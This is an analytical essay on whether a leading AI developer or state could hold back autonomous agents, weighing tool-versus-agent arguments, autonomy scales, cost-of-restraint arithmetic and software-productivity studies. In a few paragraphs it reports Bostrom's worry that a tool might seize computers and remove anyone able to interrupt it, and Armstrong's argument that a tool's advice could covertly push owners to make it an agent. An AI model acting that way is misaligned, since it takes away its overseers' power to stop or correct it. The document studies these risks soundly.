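# Can a Leading AI Developer or State Afford to Hold Back Autonomous Agents?

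## Tool AI, agent AI and capability leads

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) can use the same model in two ways. As *tool AI*, the model gives answers, predictions or plans that people check and act on. As *agent AI*, or an agent, it pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions itself without a person approving each one. A long-standing argument in AI safety is that agents will displace tools, because every human step slows the work and competitors who remove those steps will outcompete those who keep them.

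The argument depends on the assumption that some competitor is close enough to matter. A developer whose best system is a year ahead of everyone else's could sell the system's advice, keep its agents switched off, and quite possibly still have the best product on the market. It might not be forced to release the agents. A state with weak rivals is in a similar position. If they held back, both would be practising *restraint*, which means forgoing some training, use or release of agents that they could carry out.

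### Karnofsky's definitions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between tools and agents while assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making a future AI agent "Friendly" to people. He wanted to know why the AI had to be an agent, and he debated the point by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who defended the Institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on such things as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, but does not drive the car. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

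A year later Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reduced the difference to a pair of two-step instructions:

- Tool: (1) work out which action A gives the highest value of some parameter P, given the data D; (2) show the user A, with its likely consequences and the other actions that score well.
- Agent: (1) work out A in the same way; (2) carry out A.

Step 1 is the same for a tool and an agent. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to make P high in the world. He also distinguished the tool from what the Institute called an oracle, which he understood as an agent with its own goals that people keep confined and question from outside.

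The definition applies only where programmers can separate calculating from executing, which Karnofsky believed they could do in most or all modern software. Tallinn was not convinced that the two would stay separate in a very capable system. He called the prediction step "a rug" under which one could sweep every potential problem, since anything able to predict the world that well might do much more than predict. The essayist Gwern later went further, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools on both intelligence and cost.

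Because the two designs share their first step, whoever owns a strong tool already owns most of an agent. Tallinn asked whether one could convert the tool by adding a simple main loop, a short program that repeatedly calls the predictor in pursuit of a fixed goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". When another forum user reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter replied, "Tools can be used to build agents." A leader that sells only advice may therefore have *agent capability in reserve*, the ability to field agents quickly if it changes its mind. This makes holding back less risky, but it also makes the decision easier to reverse.

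Karnofsky had initially guessed that AI experts had some good reason not to worry about advanced AI, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for that reason. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he no longer thought so after getting to know the field better. This change in his view of the experts doesn't make the two-step definitions any less useful.

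### Degrees of agency

Between a route on a screen and a car that drives itself there are many intermediate arrangements, and nobody has settled where along the way the word "agent" should begin. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no widely accepted definition. Even the leading companies stress different things: OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition turns on whether the model directs its own process and its own use of software. (Engineers call the programs that an agent can call its "tools". That usage has nothing to do with tool AI.)

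An invented example makes the gradations easier to see. Suppose an online shop's checkout charges sales tax twice on some orders, and the repair takes twelve steps, from finding the faulty line to releasing the corrected program.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the engineer does | Steps that wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Names the likely cause and proposes a corrected line | Edits, tests and releases the program | 12 of 12 |
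| Step-by-step approval | Works in the code itself, but proposes each step and waits | Approves or refuses every step | 12 of 12 |
| Final approval | Searches the code, writes the repair, runs the tests, tries again if they fail | Approves the release | 1 of 12 |
| Unsupervised work | Watches the error reports, finds the fault, repairs it and releases the repair | Can read the log afterwards or shut the system down | 0 of 12 |

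The first two arrangements are tool AI and the last two are agents, because the definitions above separate them by whether a person approves each action. A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve or carry out a step before work can continue, and the first three arrangements all have one. So a developer can truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop while it sells agents, and the important questions are how many steps require that person and which ones.

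Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined a finer scale with five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything. The collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. The consultant gives feedback on work that the agent leads, and the approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The observer can monitor the agent through a log and switch it off. In the checkout example, suggestion and step-by-step approval are both near the operator end, final approval makes the engineer an approver, and unsupervised work makes her an observer. Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' own agents by risk,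 traces them back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and notes that regulation for self-driving cars already relies on similar levels.

Feng and colleagues took a single request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five levels of autonomy, changing only the user's role and keeping the model, its software and its working environment the same. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. If they are right, nothing in the technology stops a leader with a very capable model from choosing to run it at a low level of autonomy.

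*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers a second scale, which ranks systems by how much the model determines the program's course. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses which function to run, then decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper sketches the multi-step agent, one level below the top, as an ordinary loop in the surrounding program that executes the next step as long as the model judges that there is more to do. This loop is almost the same as the main loop Tallinn described in 2011, and a developer can leave it out.

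Anyone judging a leader's claim needs to know both how much a system does without supervision and how many tools it can use, because a system can be high on one measure and low on the other. Feng and colleagues compare a program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator with one that can use many programs but keeps asking its user for guidance. They also worry that people will stop reading what they approve. If an engineer approves each step without looking, the approvals delay the work without supervising it.

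One proposed test would show how autonomously a developer's system can act, however the developer sells it. An evaluator first runs the system on a task without help from a user, then adds help a little at a time until the system reaches a set success rate. A system that succeeds without help could work as an agent immediately, even if all its customers now use it for suggestions.

### Agents as products

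Developers and their customers now use AI for much more than suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, found that coding agents had become dependable on some jobs that keep a human programmer busy for around half an hour. A year earlier, their limit had been less than ten minutes. At that rate, the half-hour figure was probably out of date within months, so it is best read as a minimum. The same report describes performance as "jagged", with leading systems still failing at some simple-looking tasks and struggling to recover from basic errors in longer work.

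A product's label is a poor guide to how much the product does on its own. Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-using agent, only at their second level, where user and system work side by side. Users are often unsure too. Lassiter and Bent describe an experiment by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how much the agent would do. A leader that held back agents would therefore be withholding something its customers can already buy in some form, from it or from someone else.

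### Capability leads and kinds of leader

A *capability lead* is how far one actor's best AI is ahead of the next actor's, measured in months of progress. If one developer reaches a given level in January and its nearest rival reaches it the following January, the first developer had a twelve-month lead. The gap between today's leaders is hard to measure.

A developer can have the best model without offering customers the best product. The *agent advantage* is how much faster, cheaper or better an agent does a task than the same AI used as a tool. When this advantage is large, a rival's year-old model working as an agent can be a better buy than the leader's newest model sold as a tool. The agent does the whole job, while customers who buy the tool must also pay staff to check and carry out its advice.

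It also matters whether the leader is a company or a state. A leading company's rivals compete for its customers, staff and investors, and it can restrain only itself. If it holds back its agents, the second-best company can still sell its own. For a leading state, the threat is to security more than to sales. A state can forbid every developer on its territory to build agents, but it also has more to restrain, and its lead may depend on firms that do not want to be restrained. One organisation can be in both situations at once, as a company might be a year ahead of its domestic competitors and a month ahead of a foreign one.

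The remaining case is a single actor with no serious rival. This actor has a *secure lead*, meaning that no rival can catch up within a given period, whatever the leader does. For example, a twelve-month lead may well be secure for the next quarter but is unlikely to be secure for the next five years.

Karnofsky and Tallinn were already disagreeing about this in 2011. Tallinn pictured several groups, each running a powerful planner modelled on Google Maps. He saw "enormous strategic pressure" on the groups to improve their planners' predictions, cut the time the planners spent waiting for humans, and sabotage each other. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but did not think it very relevant. He accepted that several such systems might exist side by side, but thought it very unlikely that reckless and unethical people would be running all of them, because the first such person to switch one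 on would probably win. He wrote that if he had just switched on such a system, he might well decline to let it rewrite itself and simply ask it for what he wanted, confident of "at least a week head start", which he thought would be plenty.

This is the earliest version of the claim that a leader can do without agents, and it depends on how quickly the leader can turn a tool's advice into power. Karnofsky assumed that a good enough tool could design decisive weapons almost at once. If its plans first have to pass through factories, clinical trials or a sales force, a week's lead is useless, and even a year's may be too short.

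### Displacement and forgone gain

"Pressure to use agents" can mean a *displacement threat* or a *forgone gain*. An actor faces a displacement threat when a rival fields agents and the actor will lose existing customers, influence or security if it does not do the same. The forgone gain is the extra work, income, discoveries or military strength that an actor gives up by not using agents, and it exists even without a rival.

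A small calculation keeps them apart. Let V<sub>tool</sub> be what the leader earns in a year from advice, V<sub>agent</sub> what it would earn with agents, and D what rivals' agents would take from its advice business. Then

cost of restraint = (V<sub>agent</sub> − V<sub>tool</sub>) + D.

As an invented example, suppose a leader would gain 100 from AI that only gives advice and 160 with agents. If the leader held back, a rival one year behind could use its own agents to take 40 of the 100. Assume for simplicity that the rival could take nothing if the leader fielded its own, better agents. The leader then loses 60 + 40 = 100 by holding back. If the rival is two years behind and can take only 10, the loss falls to 70. With no rival the loss is still 60, so even a very long lead can't reduce it further.

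The early debate did not separate the desire for gain from the threat posed by competitors. The objection that Karnofsky answered in 2012 under the heading "Race for power" combined them, holding that people would build agents to gain power quickly and to outrace other teams. He blamed "shortsighted greed" in his reply, so he was mostly answering the part about gain. A year earlier, Tallinn had suggested that asking the system how to improve its own code would be the "lowest hanging fruit" for any developer unconcerned with safety. That temptation does not depend on a competitor. Karnofsky assumed that the system's owner would be tempted by something, but replied that he would want weapons and medical advances first.

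An agreement among rivals, or a law that binds them all, can reduce the threat of displacement. It does not reduce the gain forgone by holding back agents, and may increase it, since every party then leaves its agents idle. A leader that forgoes a gain this year can usually get it next year, losing only what the delay took away, whereas a leader that has lost its position may no longer be the party that decides. Some forgone gains are permanent losses, though. If agents would have found a treatment a year sooner, patients who died in that year cannot benefit from it later, and the leader would be accountable for those deaths even if it had no rivals.

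## Why agents are expected to outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents have two advantages over tools. The economic advantage, which other writers had raised most often, is that agents get more done because they do not wait for people. The other advantage is intelligence, because a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments will learn better than one that works from whatever people give it. If both arguments are right, a competitor who uses agents will have systems that are more productive and more intelligent, and Gwern concluded that a world of tools would be even less stable than people had thought.

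He mostly had free markets and armies in mind, where somebody is always competing. Some of his premises depend on that competition, but others would hold even for a developer with no rivals.

### Human steps as the bottleneck

The economic half is an application of Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

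speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). In Gwern's example, a trading program's human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, so even an infinitely fast computer could only double the program's speed. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to chip design and gives an example with a smaller gain. If writing the design takes a fifth of the total time and AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster.

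Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours, with 8 spent on the work itself and 2 on deciding what to do next and whether to accept the result. AI used as a tool speeds up only the 8 hours of work, while an agent also makes the decisions at its own speed. If the AI is 5 times faster than a person, the task takes 2 + 8/5 = 3.6 hours with the tool and 10/5 = 2 hours with the agent, so the agent is 1.8 times as fast. If the AI is 50 times faster, the task takes 2.16 hours with the tool and 0.2 hours with the agent, so the agent is 10.8 times as fast.

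For any s, the ratio is p + (1 − p)s, which here is 0.8 + 0.2s, so the agent advantage grows linearly with the AI's speed. The tenfold improvement saved the tool's user less than an hour and a half, and nearly all of the remaining time is spent on the person's share of the work. As a leader's AI improves, the leader gives up more speed by keeping people in the loop.

The ratio of 10.8 assumes that the agent needs no human time. The table below shows the same calculation for an agent that still needs one of the two human hours.

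| AI speed | Tool | Agent, no human time | Ratio | Agent, 1 human hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.8 | 2.8 hours | 1.3 |
| 50 times | 2.16 hours | 0.2 hours | 10.8 | 1.18 hours | 1.8 |
| 500 times | 2.016 hours | 0.02 hours | 100.8 | 1.018 hours | 2.0 |

If the agent still needs one hour of human work, it can never be more than twice as fast as the tool, however good the AI gets. Its speed advantage depends largely on whether it can do without that hour.

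*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that for new kinds of work, the human effort required usually still grows in proportion to the length of the task. Liang's model breaks a task into many small decisions, some of which the AI cannot predict because it does not know what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still needs twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from his assumptions, and his simulations run the same model, so they are not independent evidence. He also notes that the result could fail, because automatic tests can take over much of the checking and an agent that learned during a task might need fewer answers as it went along. The model does not cover an agent that pursues its own goals, since such an agent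 does not need a person to tell it what is wanted.

Checking also has a value that the table leaves out. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. To keep every stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, the interval would rise to 223 steps. A more reliable agent therefore needs less checking, which reduces the person's share of the job even if the agent works no faster.

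*Between Spark and Silicon* also points out that work does not always have to be done in sequence. If a person can review one part while the AI works on the next, some of the two hours no longer add to the tool's total time. A leader with money can also hire more reviewers and run many tasks in parallel, which recovers lost output but does not speed up any single task. Agents, too, can be held up by steps that must be done in order. In experiments reported in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), adding agents to a job helped most when its parts were independent and hardly at all when each part depended on the one before. Even the independent jobs fell well short of the speed-up that Amdahl's law allows.

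The bottleneck does occur in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May, and that human review of code had become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer, also Claude, now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic's retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in these figures. Still, giving the AI part of the reviewing is what one would expect from Gwern's premise, and the backlog of unread code would have formed even if Anthropic had no competitors.

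### Trading, chess and drones

Gwern supported the economic half of the argument with cases where people were already the slow or unreliable part. The clearest case for speed is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. He thought no firm could stay profitable with many people in its trading loops, so he was not too surprised by the failure at the American broker Knight Capital. In August 2012, a faulty software update there sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

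Knight is a weaker example than it looks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened that morning, and that the firm did not act on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but someone who read them and stopped the launch would not have slowed any ordinary trades. A firm can add human checks with almost no loss of speed if it puts them before the high-speed work begins.

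The reward for speed in trading also depends on the rules of the exchange. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) traces it to exchanges processing orders continuously and one at a time, which gives a profit to whoever reacts first to public news. The paper proposes that exchanges collect orders and settle them together, for example every tenth of a second, and argues that traders would then compete on price instead of speed. A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to approve an order, so the new rule would end the race for speed without bringing back human approval.

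Gwern describes how human error became the problem in advanced chess, where players may consult chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the programs and picking among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people mostly helped by preparing openings in advance. In this case, removing the human improves the play itself, which would be valuable even without an opponent. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is easy to tell when the human has stopped helping. Gwern extends the point to airliners, noting that human error now causes the great majority of accidents. That figure doesn't show that pilots make flying more dangerous, because it leaves out the accidents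 they prevent.

In Gwern's account of American military drones, the Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee a growing fleet, and the pilots it had were under pressure to approve whatever the system proposed. Any organisation whose AI does more work each year could run short of supervisors in the same way. Gwern also expected the Pentagon to move towards full autonomy to stay ahead of Russia and China, a reason that would no longer apply without those rivals.

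All these cases rest on a simpler premise, that people want tasks done for them. Gwern argues that people who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to have good directions. He also mentions YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system trained by reward (reinforcement learning) to consider the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. YouTube measured that gain against its own earlier system, so the gain didn't depend on having a competitor. It also doesn't show that viewers were better off, since the same researcher described the benefit as being able to "lead the users toward a different state".

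### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considered the intelligence half more important. His general point is that some data and some calculations are worth much more than others, so a system that can choose among them will get further with the same effort. He finds such choices at every level of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI:

- While computing an answer, the network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of the input, or spend longer on hard questions.
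- During training, a program can choose which examples to study next and how much to change the network after each one.
- Before training, another program can search for a better design for the network.
- Outside the computer, the system can run experiments and learn from what happens.

A standard toy problem shows how a program can learn from fewer examples by choosing them itself. Suppose that every point on a line is red up to some unknown boundary and blue after it, and a program must locate the boundary to within 1% of the line's length. If the points are picked at random, it will need on the order of 100 of them. If it can ask for the colour of any point, it can ask about the middle, discard the half that doesn't contain the boundary, and repeat. Seven questions are enough, because they narrow the boundary to 1/128 of the line. In general, for an acceptable error ε, the number of examples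 needed falls from being proportional to 1/ε to being proportional to log(1/ε), although real problems seldom divide so neatly.

Learning by acting can also make a system better than the people it first learned from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, began by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to a professional's level. Playing against itself made it superhuman, because it tried positions that never appeared in those records. Gwern adds that a model trained only on what experts do gets no practice in the situations experts avoid, so it may be unable to cope as soon as one arises.

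Most of these choices happen inside a computer, while restraint concerns actions in the outside world. A network concentrates on part of a photograph, for example, and AlphaGo played its training games in simulation. A developer could use every technique in the first three items and much of the fourth, and still sell a system that only gives advice. Gwern would reply that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts, because so many drivers follow its directions. That is true, but a leader can still decide whether a person has to approve each step. The intelligence half of the argument is therefore much stronger against forgoing agent-like training than against keeping agents off the market.

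Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, questioned even the link to training. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he argued that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to continue a text, which involves no goals or actions in the world. He compared the model to a forklift, which makes a weak driver stronger than a champion weightlifter but does not decide what to lift. The driver could be a person or a small agent built on top of the model. Barak was describing how developers used their computing power in 2023. They have since put more effort into training models to act, so the agent part may no longer be small. He did not doubt that people would build agents or find them useful.

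*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a related proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to keep AI's scientific benefits without building agents. They want to develop a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting to change it. The precedent is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and has already sped up research. AlphaFold shows that a tool can be extremely valuable, but not whether an agent with the same knowledge, free to run its own experiments, would be more valuable still.

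### An agent can act as a tool

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can refrain from every action except giving its answer. Since the agent's options include all of the tool's, its best option is never worse than the tool's, and the agent can do better where acting helps.

He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to leave things alone and enough time to benefit from its early experiments. An agent that is still learning can do worse than a tool, and a buyer who needs good results this month may not be able to wait for it to improve.

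The proof also leaves out the resources needed to build an agent. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data. He expects their advantages to outweigh these difficulties eventually, and by more as computers improve. Until then, a developer with a fixed budget might get a better product by spending all of it on a tool. The proof also shows only that an agent is never worse than a tool, so the two may be equally good. On a task where acting adds nothing, customers have no reason to switch to an agent.

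The argument fails altogether for safety. To the extent that a tool in Karnofsky's sense is safe, it is safe because the program has no step that carries out the plan. An agent behaving as a tool still has that step, but either it chooses not to use it or its owner has disabled it for now. The larger set of options that guarantees the agent's performance also includes every harmful action the tool could not take.

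The proof implies, however, that if a leader trains an agent and lets customers use it only for advice, it keeps most of whatever the training added to the system's intelligence. The leader gives up the system's ability to act, but can restore it later.

### Tools that drift towards agency

In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that ordinary software, with a separate program for each job, could not do everything. A modern economy contains far too many kinds of work, and by the time programmers had covered them all, some jobs would have changed and new ones would have appeared. Software that could learn new jobs would therefore be enormously useful, especially if it could learn to write software. This is a good reason to expect that people will want *general* AI, whether or not they have rivals. A general system can still be a tool,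 however, if it learns any job but leaves a person to carry out the result.

Bostrom also argued that tools may be less safe than they look. Suppose a programmer tells a powerful system only what would count as a solution and leaves it to search for one. To search efficiently, the system may have to plan what to explore first and which resources to use. Bostrom feared that such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the search. He thought that if powerful tools will contain something like an agent anyway, it is better to design an agent openly, so that the programmers can see its goals.

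Bostrom's point applies mainly to tools that search very widely for a way to achieve something in the world. A program that predicts the side effects of a plan its user has written selects its answer for accuracy, which leaves much less room for such surprises. His point also doesn't change the agent's economic advantage. If he is right, a leader gains less safety by holding back, which would make giving up that advantage harder to justify.

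Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made another argument in *Tools want to become agents*. When an owner asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most powerful of them. Whatever the goal, the tool's best advice will usually be to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal, and this advice gets better as the AI becomes more capable. The tool doesn't have to recommend this openly, since a complicated plan might have the same effect without anyone noticing.

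One reply to Armstrong's post argued that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not change the plan's content, which may still advise building an agent. Another conceded that the argument works in a toy example but said the real question is how far it extends to real systems. The "want" in the post's title does not require the tool to desire anything, only that its advice is good and its owner follows it. A leader that has decided against agents can refuse a plan to build one.

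Refusing agents is harder on Armstrong's indirect route, in which people consult a tool so often and follow it so reliably that it might as well be acting. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. When people are unsure of their goal and a powerful tool is easy to consult, the quickest way to reach the goal can be to let the tool set the policy and simply carry it out. To take back control, they would have to learn the information the tool uses, which may be more than a person can hold. People in the model give up control to reach the goal sooner, even without pressure from competitors. A leader could therefore keep a human in every loop and still end up with something close to agents, because the humans had stopped making decisions.

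### Which premises need a rival

Experience so far fits Gwern's prediction. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's 2012 critique, one participant credited Karnofsky with predicting that tools would come first, and Gwern with predicting that people would rush to turn them into agents because it was so lucrative. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies build agents because they appeal to users and excite investors. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like, whether or not anyone intends it. But all of these companies had close competitors, so their behaviour can't show what one of them would have done alone, and the premises have to be sorted by their logic instead.

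| Premise | Does it need a rival? | What is left for a lone actor |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps limit speed | No | Slower work |
| A tiny lead in speed takes the whole profit, as in trading | Yes | Nothing |
| Human errors spoil the result, as in advanced chess | No | Worse results on some tasks |
| Supervisors become scarce as the work grows | No | Higher wages, or less work done |
| People want results more than advice | No | Less satisfied customers or citizens |
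| Systems that choose their own data and experiments learn better | No | Slower progress, if the leader also forgoes this in training |
| An armed force must keep ahead of its enemies | Yes | Nothing |
| People differ, so somebody will choose agents | Needs another actor able to build them | Little, unless its own staff or customers can |

Most of the premises hold even if an actor has no rival. But a lone actor that held back agents would only forgo a gain, with no risk of being displaced.

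Gwern accepts that law, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The reason given is that people want to arrive, not merely to know the way, and they would want this whatever AI anyone else had. By Amdahl's law, the gain from using an agent also grows as AI improves, provided the agent can take over the human steps. A commenter on Armstrong's post saw how this would work in practice, asking how anyone could stop people from making a tool a little more of an agent each time it seemed like a good idea.

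These reasons suggest that agents will always be attractive, but they don't establish whether that attraction will outweigh the reasons to wait. Gwern makes an exception for agents that are "considerably worse" than tools. An agent that usually works very well might still count as worse if its rare failures were bad enough. Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is on Gwern's reading list, expected specialised tools to win on economic grounds.

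The hypothetical leader from the previous section illustrates the difference. By holding back, it gives up 60 a year if it has no rival, 70 if a rival is two years behind and 100 if a rival is one year behind. Suppose that fielding agents carries an 8% chance each year of an accident that causes a loss of 1,000, for an expected loss of 80 a year, and that holding back eliminates this risk. The leader should then hold back if it is alone or two years ahead, and field its agents if it is only one year ahead. The extra 60 is an incentive to field agents in all three cases, as Gwern said it would be. If better AI raised that 60 to 90 and the risk stayed the same, even a leader with no rival would have reason to field its agents.

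## What a leader gives up by keeping to tools

To put a price on restraint, a leader has to know how much more it would get from an agent than from the same model used as a tool. Few studies measure this. Most compare people who use AI in some form with people who use none, and so credit agents with gains that tools would have brought anyway. The agent advantage is the ratio between the two gains:

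agent advantage = (output with agents / output without AI) ÷ (output with tools / output without AI).

Suppose that agents raise a team's output by 50% and tools raise it by 25%. The agent advantage is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, and a leader that kept to tools would lose a sixth of the output it could have had with agents. If a study reports only the gain from agents, the agent advantage can't be larger than that gain, as long as tools don't make people slower.

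### Software

The best evidence comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and subtract the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

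Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early 2025 level, from 21.2 a month to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise was a company-wide trend, and the main estimate without it is 1.46 times. That estimate is uncertain, because two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically secure. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, where the gains were largest, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

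The 1.46 figure compares using AI with not using it. By the end of the period, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests, presumably many of them with agents, but nobody there was using the same models only for advice. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the advantage of agents over advice alone at that company.

In the same data, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review spread from about 19% to 84%. By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of pull requests with a human comment went from 8.3 per developer each month at the start to 9.3 at the end. Output per developer doubled, but the part that someone had demonstrably read grew by only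 about an eighth. A leader that insisted on a real human check of every change would lose much of the gain unless it hired more reviewers. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although that is a coarse measure of quality.

Other companies' code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no visible AI involvement, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with it. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about half before such agents existed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that changes made by people and AI together closed faster than those made by either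 alone, and that most of them closed without explicit review. Mixed teams may therefore be faster partly because they skip the human review that is supposed to make their work safe.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closest to comparing agents with tools. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They measured the effects of three kinds of AI. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves its changes. An autonomous agent takes an assigned task and returns a finished pull request. The table shows how much each kind adds to the effect of those above it, about five to seven months after adoption.

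| Kind of AI | Lines changed | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Pull requests | Releases (versions issued to users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agent | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agent | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

The paper's headline figures are the sums of these effects, about 180% for commits and 30% for releases. Dividing the total multiplier by the autocomplete multiplier gives an agent advantage of about 2.79/1.36 = 2.05 for commits, but only 1.30/1.10 = 1.18 for releases. The hypothetical leader of the earlier sections earned 100 a year from advice and 160 with agents, an advantage of 1.6. With an advantage of 1.18, it would forgo 18 a year instead of 60.

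The 1.18 ratio needs several corrections, not all in the same direction. Demirer and colleagues measured autocomplete in 2022 and agents from 2025, so the ratio reflects three years of model improvements as well as the difference between advising and acting. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gains rose sharply after a stronger model, Opus 4.5, came out. But the releases column leaves out whatever autonomous agents contributed. A developer who really approves every step of a supervised agent is also using tool AI by this report's definition. If supervised agents count as tools, autonomous agents multiply commits by a further 1.14 and pull requests by 1.41.

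Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each later stage. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose AI's output at one stage grew without limit while human effort at the next stayed fixed. In their model, the next stage's output would then grow by a factor of at most

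(1 − θ)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when its input from the stage below rises by 1%. With an illustrative θ of 0.5 the limit is 1.26, and with 0.9 it is 2.15. Unlimited code would still produce only a limited amount of finished software.

This limit applies only while people handle the later stages. In the same model, an AI system that works closer to the final product has a larger effect because its gains pass through fewer bottlenecks. MIT Sloan's summary of the study likewise says that the benefit depends on easing the later steps. If agents learn to review and release software well, their advantage in this field will grow, and a leader that keeps to tools will give up more. Software can also be finished without being useful. New apps multiplied in most of the four marketplaces the researchers tracked, but total use of new apps did not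 increase in any of them.

### AI research

The evidence on AI research comes mostly from the laboratories, which have a commercial interest in it, and none of it compares agents with tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of its human researchers. People still set the research priorities and judged the results. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

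Intervening once or twice in a day's work is much less than approving every step. The figure shows that people could not yet leave the agent alone on the longer tasks, so they still spent some time on them. It doesn't show how long the same tasks would have taken if the model had only given advice.

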